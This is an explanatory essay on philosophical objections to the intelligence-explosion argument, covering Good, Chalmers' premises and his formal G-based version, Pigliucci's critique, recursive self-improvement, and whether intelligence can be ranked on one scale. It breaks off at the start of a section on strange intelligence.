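# Can a mind make itself smarter without limit? Philosophical objections to the technological singularity

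## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level because each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Many writers call it an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. Science fiction writers and futurists spread it from the 1980s on, and academic philosophers began to study it seriously only around 2010.

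The argument for an intelligence explosion is some sixty years old. The philosophical objections to it fall into two groups, both of which attack particular steps in the argument. Massimo Pigliucci and others deny that intelligence is a single quantity that a designer could keep increasing. Other critics ask what the "self" in self-improvement is, and whether a system could understand, judge and rewrite itself well enough for the gains to continue.

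### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician Irving John Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

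This argument has a gap, because a machine that is a better designer than humans is not obviously able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the first machine, it lies within the range of what humans can design. A better designer than humans can go beyond that range, so the machine can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the next one. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

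Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity. Machine design is one of those activities, so the machine surpasses people at it by definition, and nobody has to show that intelligence and design ability go together. But the definition is so demanding that a machine could be far cleverer than any human in most respects without meeting it.

Good's sentence about the last invention also includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers' quotation omits this condition, but Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* includes it. The condition bears on whether an intelligence explosion would go well for humans, but does not affect the argument that one would happen.

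### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how technological progress seemed to be accelerating towards a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in a 2005 book.

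These writers plainly did not all mean the same thing, and Chalmers separates three uses:

- In the loose sense, a singularity is any process in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences.
- In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.
- In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite and whether or not the machines also become faster.

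Chalmers uses the moderate sense throughout, and the objections are to a singularity in that sense. Someone could accept a singularity in the loose sense, in which new technology arrives faster and has surprising effects, and still reject the moderate one.

The strict sense comes from combining Good's idea with the speed explosion, which the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stated compactly in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that period.

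That calculation concerns only speed. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does a thousand times more of the same thinking in a given time, and Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could in principle occur separately, but he thinks they would reinforce each other. He gives the example of machines that take two subjective years to produce a successor both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which would take just under four years, the machines would run 1,024 times as fast as the first ones and be about 2.6 times as intelligent. Speed grows far more than intelligence in this example, and much of the drama in popular accounts also comes from speed.

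Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed or intelligence. He claims only that both might go far beyond the human level before they reach a physical limit, since human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near one.

### Chalmers' argument in stages

Chalmers wanted a version of the argument in which a sceptic would have to point to the premise that fails. It uses three labels, and the first is narrower than everyday usage:

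- *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
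3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

The argument's timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. Others had made bolder forecasts. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

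Chalmers defines the "defeaters" in "absent defeaters" narrowly, as things that stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from *using* a capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war could do that, and so could a shortage of energy or money, a legal ban, or a lack of interest in building successors. If anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the argument would be empty, because it would conclude only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. On Chalmers's definition, if machines of a certain intelligence are unable to design better ones, a premise is false and the argument fails. Chalmers admits that the border is blurry for resource limits, which one could describe either way. But most of the philosophical objections clearly deny a premise, such as the objection that "more intelligent" has no definite meaning, or that no system could rewrite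 itself reliably.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be an AI. For the second, he argues that people will probably reach AI by an "extendible" method, such as machine learning, which they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Brain simulation is not extendible, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. The third premise rests on Good's reasoning, which Chalmers extends to a chain of successively more intelligent systems. He supports it with the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

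In this argument, a system called AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+ system, and the difference in intelligence between them sets a minimum step. If AI₁ creates AI₂, which exceeds it by at least that step, AI₂ creates AI₃ in the same way, and so on, then enough steps add up to AI++. Without the minimum step, the gains could shrink each time and the series could level off not far above the human level.

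John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers sets this dispute aside by measuring intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, wholly by behaviour. A system with superintelligent outputs then counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious or understands anything. That seems right, because a machine that designs better machines would set off the explosion even if it had no inner life.

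The article drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four that treated a singularity as likely and about eleven more that leaned that way or were sympathetic to the idea. He counted three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholly sceptical, and said that only three of those seven engaged with the premises in detail. In 2010 he had offered a second ground for premise 1, that blind evolution produced human-level intelligence and so human designers should manage it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Only planets where it does evolve have anyone to look back on the process, so our existence is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it was. Chalmers then gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on brain simulation.

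### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. Chalmers acknowledges this, writing that without the assumption the notions of AI+ and AI++ would not even make sense. He proceeds as if some measure assigned an intelligence value to every system, and only later offers a version that replaces intelligence with G, his label for any ability that amplifies itself.

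The label AI+ assumes that intelligence can be ranked, so that a system comes out above or below the most intelligent human. AI++ also assumes that distances in intelligence can be compared, since its definition compares the gap between a machine and a human with the gap between a human and a mouse. The minimum step in the chain from AI₁ to AI₂ is also a distance. A ranking does not supply these distances, just as the order in which runners finish a race does not show how large the gaps between them were. A critic could object that minds do not fall into a single order, because each of two minds may be better than the other at something, or that they do but the distances between them mean nothing.

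The other assumption is about what gets better. In his 1965 abstract, Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess at. No machine in this picture changes itself. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attribute a slightly different idea to him, that machines would one day be smart enough to "make themselves smarter". A parent who raises a cleverer child has not become cleverer, and may have reasons to hesitate that a person improving their own memory would not have. Whether the successor is the same system or a new one therefore affects what motive a machine would have for continuing, and what it would have to know about itself to do so.

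### Recursive self-improvement and seed AI

Both pictures describe a mechanism usually called recursive self-improvement, in which improvements made in one round increase the ability to make improvements in the next. Human knowledge also builds on what earlier generations found out, and its growth has accelerated, but the brains that do the work have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. In recursive self-improvement, the system making the improvements gets better too.

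The purest case is what Yudkowsky called a "seed AI", a term he said he had invented. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI* (1999), he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to build new infrastructure rapidly, by which he meant nanotechnology. He added that this requires self-awareness, but only in the sense of having a model of oneself, which does not imply conscious experience. Chalmers allows that a system well below the human level could in principle start the process if it had the particular ability to improve itself or to design improved systems, though he does not think it obvious that any such system would exist.

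A seed AI also needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist who surveyed self-improving software, pointed out that a gain in one area may bring a loss in another, which makes it hard to establish that a system has improved. The difficulty of ranking minds therefore recurs at every round, when the system (or somebody watching it) has to rank its new version against its old one.

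For decades hardly anyone had a practical reason to care about this argument, but that had changed by late 2026. In November, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) said that AI systems could now program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods, well enough to make recursive self-improvement plausible. Conitzer named four start-ups in the field: Recursive, which is wholly devoted to the aim, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) described two large laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, as racing to automate AI research. Later in November, Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted a stock-market filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition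 of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The essay also reported a dispute over how far outside measurements by the non-profit METR support such claims. Companies about to sell shares have an interest in sounding powerful, and Conitzer concedes that direct evidence is thin. As a small test, he gave a commercial AI system a single prompt to train a language model from scratch. It did so without further help and improved the model when asked, but the model was still far weaker than the system that had built it.

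Researchers have not settled what would count as recursive self-improvement. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense, and soon found that its members meant different things by the term. In one case, AI speeds up the whole process but people still carry out some of the steps, which Conitzer thinks already seems to be happening. In others, AI does all the work and people only supply the hardware or approve each proposal. All of these fit the broad definition, which requires only that improvements in one round help to produce the next. The "self" that improves is then something like a company with its staff, computers and models, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI would have to improve itself alone.

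## Pigliucci's objection and Chalmers' reply

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York in 2009. The next day, in November, he published a scathing account of the talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). The IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technologies, reposted it in 2014, and a reader who finds only that copy could easily mistake it for a response to Chalmers' 2010 article, which deals with several of Pigliucci's complaints.

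Much of the post is mockery, including a joke about Chalmers' haircut, but it also contains some serious objections. The one about measuring intelligence has held up best.

### Undefined terms, missing reasons and extrapolation

Pigliucci complained first that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers had given a version of the talk at a conference in New York a few weeks earlier, and a listener's blog note, *David Chalmers* (2009), defines the three terms much as the later article does. Perhaps Chalmers was less clear the second time. But all three definitions rely on the idea of being more or less intelligent, so they help only if that idea is clear.

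Pigliucci wrote that intelligence is hard to define and even harder to measure, and that without a quantitative measure nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++. He overstated the problem for AI+, since identifying it requires only a ranking. Other philosophers share the underlying doubt. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. According to The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again*, Ned Block suggested at a seminar on Chalmers' paper that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not lead to an intelligence explosion.

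The complaint about extrapolation is weaker. Pigliucci took the argument to project the growth of computing power into an explosion of intelligence. He objected that extrapolating a trend is unreliable unless one understands its causes, and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence. When he raised this after the talk, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", though Pigliucci's colleagues remembered him using it several times. The philosopher Richard Brown, who was also there, could not recall, but he replied on The Brains Blog that it made no difference, because Chalmers had relied on the evolutionary argument and on extendible methods.

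In the article, Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because he thinks the main obstacle is software and that nobody has come close to finding the right algorithms. Pigliucci largely agrees on this point, since he also concludes that there is more to intelligence than computing power. Chalmers does still extrapolate in places. One of his arguments for the step from AI to AI+ is that every computing product soon becomes obsolete, so human-level AI should too. His claim that AI++ will follow "soon after" AI+ relies on the later systems having much faster hardware than human brains. If hardware progress stalled, the chain of successors could still form, but it might take much longer than decades.

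Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of giving no reasons for his premises and leaving sceptics to prove him wrong. This is unfair to the argument as a whole. The New Atlantis, which reported live from the earlier conference, described Chalmers discussing extendible methods and proposing simulated evolution as the most likely route. The charge is fairer where Chalmers considers whether humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence, since he answers that there is little reason to think so. But he also argues that the range of possible minds is vast, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently come close to the top of it. This supports the claim that much more intelligent minds are possible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could find a way to build them, or whether those minds could build better ones in turn.

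### Whether "absent defeaters" empties the argument

According to Pigliucci, when someone asked Chalmers what a defeater was, he answered that it was more or less any human or natural obstacle to the development of AI. Pigliucci replied that the argument then amounts to saying that a claim is true unless something proves it false.

The narrow definition in the article avoids this, because a lack of capacity does not count as a defeater. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build more intelligent systems, or a desire to prevent them. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster. He assumes that anyone with a capacity will use that capacity if they have sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. The premises are therefore claims about what systems are able to do, and such claims can be false.

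The resulting conclusion is weaker. At the seminar described on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that human extinction was more likely than a singularity, and listed alien attack, a global pandemic and a science experiment gone wrong among the possible causes. In his published reply to Prinz, Chalmers said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. Prinz's prediction is compatible with that conclusion, because extinction would be a defeater.

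Resource limits cause more trouble, because they fall on the blurry border between a defeater and a lack of capacity. Chalmers says this will not matter much for his purposes, but he also notes that most feedback loops in nature end because resources run short, so the disputed category includes the most common way for such a process to end. Suppose each generation of machines needs ten times as much energy to design and build as the one before, and the sixth needs more than the Earth can supply. If the fifth generation has the capacity to build the sixth and merely lacks the energy, the argument is sound and a defeater has stopped the explosion. If the fifth generation lacks the capacity, a premise is false. The physical facts are the same in both descriptions. For evidence about resource needs to count against the argument, its defenders would have to say in advance what resources a system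 may draw on when they ask what it is able to do. Pigliucci's charge of emptiness fails if they do this.

### Algorithms, and what has changed since 2009

Pigliucci thought AI research had achieved little despite decades of effort, probably because human intelligence "may not be algorithmic", at least not in the way computer programs are. An algorithm is a procedure that solves a problem in a finite number of steps. He held that intelligence results from the activity of a physical brain, so he was not suggesting anything supernatural. In a postscript to the Rationally Speaking post, he claimed only that brains are not directly analogous to computers. He added that if someone defines "algorithm" broadly enough to cover everything, the word explains nothing.

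Chalmers can accept all of this. In his article, an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense, or even a computational system. If brains are intelligent because of a physical process that no program can reproduce, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same process. Anyone who agrees with Pigliucci that the brain is a physical system needs a further reason to think nobody could build such a device.

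He gave two possible reasons in a comment under a later post. Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, distinguished between simulating a thing and the thing itself, noting that a computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar. He also doubted that minds could run on just any material. He pointed out that silicon has a much more limited chemistry than carbon, so it is far from obvious that silicon-based life is possible. The photosynthesis comparison may well work for consciousness, but it does not fit machine design. A designer produces a design, which is information, and if a simulated designer came up with a design that worked, engineers could build from it. A reader had made a similar point under the 2009 post, arguing that a simulated tornado cannot destroy a house, but a simulated brain in control of a body should be able to walk and talk.

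In his 2011 post, which was mainly about Kurzweil, Pigliucci promised to answer Chalmers in an academic publication. In *Mind uploading*, Pigliucci (2014) discusses Chalmers' claims about transferring a human mind to a computer. In a passage quoted by the IEET, he relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's distinction between "modular" and "global" mental processes. On Fodor's view, only the modular processes are computational in any strong sense, and consciousness is one of the global ones. This matters for whether an uploaded person would be conscious, but it would matter for an intelligence explosion only if designing machines also depended on global processes that no machine could carry out.

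Pigliucci's remarks about the state of AI are out of date. In 2009 he wrote that machines were nowhere near being intelligent, citing Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but was good at nothing else. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how ChatGPT could answer questions, write essays and poems, imitate famous authors and generate convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. Conitzer reported that by late 2026 AI systems could also program and do research for long periods. These systems are programs running on digital computers, so a lack of progress can no longer support the suspicion that intelligence is not algorithmic. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so denying that these systems are intelligent in the way people are would not affect his argument.

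Pigliucci also claimed that computers already had far more computing power than human minds, which was doubtful even then. He inferred that computers must lack something else. A reader objected that an Intel processor of the time had about 730 million transistors, while a brain has a hundred billion neurons. Pigliucci answered that neurons do not work like transistors. That is true, but it makes his own comparison between computers and minds just as hard to justify.

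The difficulty of measuring intelligence does not depend on the state of technology in 2009. Pigliucci raised a similar problem in 2011 about Kurzweil's claim that technological change is exponential. He wrote that one can plot the speed of microprocessors, but that speed is only one aspect of technological change, and it is highly questionable whether all the aspects can be put on a single scale.

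### The argument without intelligence

When Pigliucci and others raised the problem of measurement at the 2009 talk, Chalmers replied that his argument depended only on a quantity called G. Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had not specified G, the cognitive capacities he associated with it, or the mathematical function connecting the two. One reader of the blog guessed that G was the general factor, g, which summarises the correlations between people's scores on mental tests, but the article makes clear that G is something quite different.

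There, Chalmers acknowledges that there may be no single thing that deserves the name "intelligence", or that a notion that works for humans may not extend to machines. He therefore starts from cognitive capacities, meaning specific abilities that can be compared between systems. Two of these, G and H, take the roles that intelligence alone played in the original argument. G amplifies itself, because an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is an ability that we care about, such as skill in some kind of reasoning.

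The formal version uses these definitions:

- A *parameter* assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. It measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity.
- *G′* (read "G prime") is the ability to create systems with G. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates.
- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, its advantage in H is proportionately at least as large. A system with 20% more G must have at least 20% more H.
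- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which all systems exceed that level of H.
- A system is *downstream* from us if we start a chain of systems that leads to it and G rises at every step.
- G is *self-amplifying* relative to us if we can create a system with more G than we have, and G strictly tracks G′ in systems downstream from us.

The argument's first premise is that some G is self-amplifying relative to us, and its second is that G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, both G and H will far exceed human levels.

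To see how the first half works, suppose humans have a G of 100 and the best system they can create, AI₁, has a G of 110.

1. AI₁ has 1.1 times as much G as humans. Call this ratio δ.
2. Because G strictly tracks G′, the best system that AI₁ can create must have at least 1.1 times as much G as the best system humans can create. Humans can reach 110, so AI₁ can reach at least 121.
3. Call the system with 121 AI₂. It has 1.1 times as much G as AI₁, so it can create a system with at least 1.1 × 121, or about 133.
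4. The same reasoning applies at every later step. After n generations G is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ, and since δ is greater than 1, this eventually passes any number one cares to name.

If "far beyond human" means a hundredfold increase, a δ of 1.1 reaches that in 49 generations and a δ of 2 in seven. The second half of the conclusion follows from the second premise. G can rise as high as we like, and a high enough G guarantees any level of H, so H can rise as high as we like too.

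The derivation is valid, so a critic has to deny a premise, as Chalmers intended. If the gains diminished from one generation to the next, G would not strictly track G′ and the first premise would be false.

### When G explodes and H does not

Suppose G starts at 1 and doubles with each generation. In the first case, H always equals G. In the second, H = 10G/(10 + G).

| Generation | G, and H in the first case | H in the second case |
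|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.62 |
| 7 | 128 | 9.28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.90 |

In the first case, G tracks H strictly as well as loosely, and both explode. In the second, G and H rise together at every step and look closely linked for the first few generations. But H never passes 10, because 10G is always less than 10 times (10 + G). After ten generations, the machines have about a thousand times as much G as their makers but less than eleven times as much H. Loose tracking requires some level of G that guarantees an H above 10, and no such level exists. So the second premise is false, though the first is still true.

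Chalmers calls this problem a correlation obstacle. A capacity amplifies itself without also improving the abilities that matter to us. Programming ability might explode, for instance, without a similar increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, or to make peace. Forecasting could behave like H in the second case if the available data limited accuracy more than the forecaster's skill did. Chalmers leaves open how strongly self-amplifying capacities correlate with other abilities, but suspects that there are enough such correlations to make any explosion interesting.

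A ceiling on H also matters only if it is low. Chalmers allows that G and H need to keep rising only until they are far beyond human levels. If a tenfold increase in H were enough to transform the world, the second case would reach it by the seventh generation.

Loose tracking is also a modest requirement because it sets no speed. Suppose G doubles each generation and H, starting from 1, goes up by one unit each time. H then rises without limit, as the definition requires, but a hundredfold increase takes 99 generations, by which time G has multiplied by about 6 × 10²⁹. This would still count as a success under the formal argument. Physical limits might well end the process first, and the argument does not guarantee that H would rise within decades.

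Chalmers offers two ways to weaken the premises. One is to require the correlations only in a particular type of system, such as machines with a certain architecture. The argument then requires each successor to be of the same type. The other is to let G track H′, the ability to create systems with H, instead of H itself. If H is happiness, for example, a gifted designer might be no happier than anyone else but still be able to create happy systems. This helps when a ceiling comes from the way the designing machines are built, since they could build a different kind of machine, but not when the ceiling comes from the task itself, as with a forecast that no available data could improve.

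### Finding a real G

Chalmers' version of the argument answers one form of Pigliucci's objection because it does not need intelligence to be a single quantity. Someone who thinks the word covers a mixed collection of abilities can still ask whether one of them amplifies itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied in a similar way that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so the conclusion would still be enormously significant.

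But the general version still needs measurement. In the second case above, H goes up whenever G does, so the two numbers rank all systems in the same order and, by Chalmers' basic definition, measure the same capacity. Yet that capacity doubles forever on one scale and levels off below 10 on the other. Chalmers mentions in passing that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument needs this requirement, because strict tracking compares ratios, and a ranking alone doesn't determine what counts as 10% more. Chalmers similarly concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure.

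Choosing a narrower ability, such as Chalmers' own example of programming, reduces the problem of comparison but does not remove it, because the choice of scale can still be hard. Suppose an old system makes errors in 2% of its programs and a new one in 1%. The new system is twice as good if one counts failures, but about 1% better if one counts successes. Programs also differ in speed, clarity and security, and one system may write faster code while another writes safer code.

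Programming ability would also have to amplify itself. Chalmers thinks it "not unreasonable" to expect that we can create better programmers than ourselves and that these will create better ones in turn. But making a better AI programmer also requires deciding which experiments to run and finding the necessary data and computing power, and two systems that program equally well might differ greatly at these tasks. AI research ability is a better candidate because it includes them. One could even define it as the ability to create systems that are good at AI research, so that better researchers could, by definition, create better researchers. However, the definition would not show that any researcher can create one better than itself, or how much better.

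Those questions are difficult to test because G′ is a maximum. In Conitzer's trial, a commercial AI system trained a language model far weaker than itself. This result gives only a lower bound on G′. The system might have done better with more time, computing power or instruction, so the trial does not establish that its G′ was below its G.

Chalmers' starting point, "Let AI₀ be us", is also ambiguous, because "us" could mean an individual or a community. Teams and companies create AI systems, and a research community can do more than its best member. Suppose the community creates a machine that is 10% better at AI research than the best individual. Strict tracking then implies that the machine can create better successors than that individual could, but not that it can outdo the community that made it. For the chain to continue, the machine would have to surpass the whole community, or people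 would have to run many copies of it and get them to work together well. The second option seems realistic for software, but it needs a separate argument.

Chalmers reports an analogy that shows why the choice of G matters. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience proposed a "superteacher", someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we can train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better. He also suspects that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains. He adds that defenders of the original argument can say that AI design differs from teaching in these respects.

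The form of the argument is the same in both cases, so any support for an explosion has to come from facts about the particular ability. Chalmers says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. Pigliucci's complaint that G is unspecified therefore still has some force. Chalmers has defined what a G would be and given a plausible example, but he has not shown, by any measure, that programming ability amplifies itself or that the abilities we care about would rise with it. Those who predict an explosion need to show both.

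## Whether intelligence can be put on one scale

An intelligence explosion would be a kind of growth, so there has to be something that grows. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, therefore expects a singularity hypothesis to begin by specifying a quantity. Only then can anyone claim that its growth will speed up and change the course of history. Most people specify intelligence, and critics reply that intelligence is not one thing. That reply can mean at least four different claims:

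- *No such property.* Nothing in the world corresponds to the word "intelligence".
- *No privileged weights.* There are many mental abilities, and there is no correct way to combine them into one score.
- *Only a partial order.* Some systems are more intelligent than others, but nobody can rank certain pairs, because each member of the pair is better at something.
- *No units.* All systems fall into a single ranking, but the distances between them mean nothing.

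These claims weaken the singularity argument to very different degrees, and critics often defend one but draw a conclusion that would follow only from another.

### Whether there is anything to measure

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) divide AI researchers into two camps, with many people in between. Realists hold that a single universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. When larger models do better on many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see separate improvements on separate tests.

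Pluralists give the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where remembering landmarks works better. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists answer that all these animals are solving the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists reply that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description.

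The singularity argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. A biologist could release both animals in both places and record which of them got home. Each animal would then have two scores, whatever one thinks about the problem they were solving, but the biologist would have no reason to add the two scores together.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism also has a drawback. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, would then be more useful to study.

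The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He suggested that people may improve things slowly because they lack a general theory of betterness. If someone discovered the theory and built a machine that makes things better, the machine could improve itself, including its ability to improve things, and would soon be overwhelmingly better than everything else. This is implausible because "better" only sums up many unrelated good features, and there is no reason to expect one technique to improve them all. Hanson suspected that "intelligent" is a similar summary of doing well at mental tasks.

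The parody shows that having one word for many abilities is no evidence of a common cause that a designer could keep increasing. The word can still be meaningful, since cars really are better than they were in 1920, though no single discovery made them so. Someone persuaded by the parody has to give up AI+ and AI++ as Chalmers defines them, but can fall back on his version with capacity G. So although this is the most radical of the four claims, it does little harm to an opponent who names a specific capacity.

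### Athletes who each win a different event

Suppose four athletes compete in three events, and judges give them marks out of ten.

| Athlete | Sprint | High jump | Javelin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Dov | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ada, Ben and Cleo are all better athletes than Dov because each beats him in every event. One competitor *dominates* another if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Ada, Ben and Cleo each win an event, so none of them dominates either of the other two. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking.

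Adding up the marks would give a ranking, but the ranking would depend on how much each event counts. With equal weights, the first three tie on 20. Ada wins with 29 if the sprint counts double, and Cleo wins if the javelin does. Dov comes last whatever the weights are, as long as every event counts for something.

Decathlon officials weight the events by using tables that convert times and distances into points. At the 1984 Olympics the British decathlete Daley Thompson appeared to have missed the world record by one point. The sport then adopted new tables, on which the same performance beat the old record.

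The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks minds are like these athletes. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium, he challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than a human at other things. A commentator in The New Atlantis added that dogs respond to human tone of voice and body language in ways that chimpanzees cannot, and that crows use tools while dogs don't.

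Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept doesn't follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives the example of a baseball player in centre field, who needs to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Its author says every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than he is, because they beat him at all of these skills. In the same way, a machine that beat every human at every mental ability would be smarter than humans, however many abilities there are.

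Good's definition from 1965 already has this form, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Chalmers' AI+ instead has to be more intelligent than "the most intelligent human", and in a partial order there may be no such person, only many people whom nobody dominates. A defender could repair the definition by requiring AI+ to dominate every human, but this would be very strict, since a machine that was worse than one person at one unimportant thing would fail.

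Dominance also depends on which abilities are on the list. If we added one event in which Dov is the best, the others would no longer dominate him. A reader commenting on the Princeton post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, but may not know the component skills of intelligence nearly as well.

A weaker requirement is that a machine be better at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The standard works well for a single comparison with humans but is less reliable for a chain of successors. In the table, Ben beats Ada at two events out of three, Cleo beats Ben at two out of three, and Ada beats Cleo at two out of three. If these were three generations of machines, each new one would be better than the last at most things,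 but the next improvement by the same standard could lead back to Ada.

Such a loop can exist even if a system must be better at nearly every ability to count as better overall. With 100 abilities, one can construct a loop of 100 systems in which each is better than the previous one at 99 abilities. Each step combines 99 small gains with one enormous loss. So the fact that each generation is better at almost everything than the one before does not by itself imply overall progress. Engineers could avoid such loops by testing every new system against all its ancestors, or by rejecting any change that causes a large loss.

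### Strange intelligence and the chimpanzee reply

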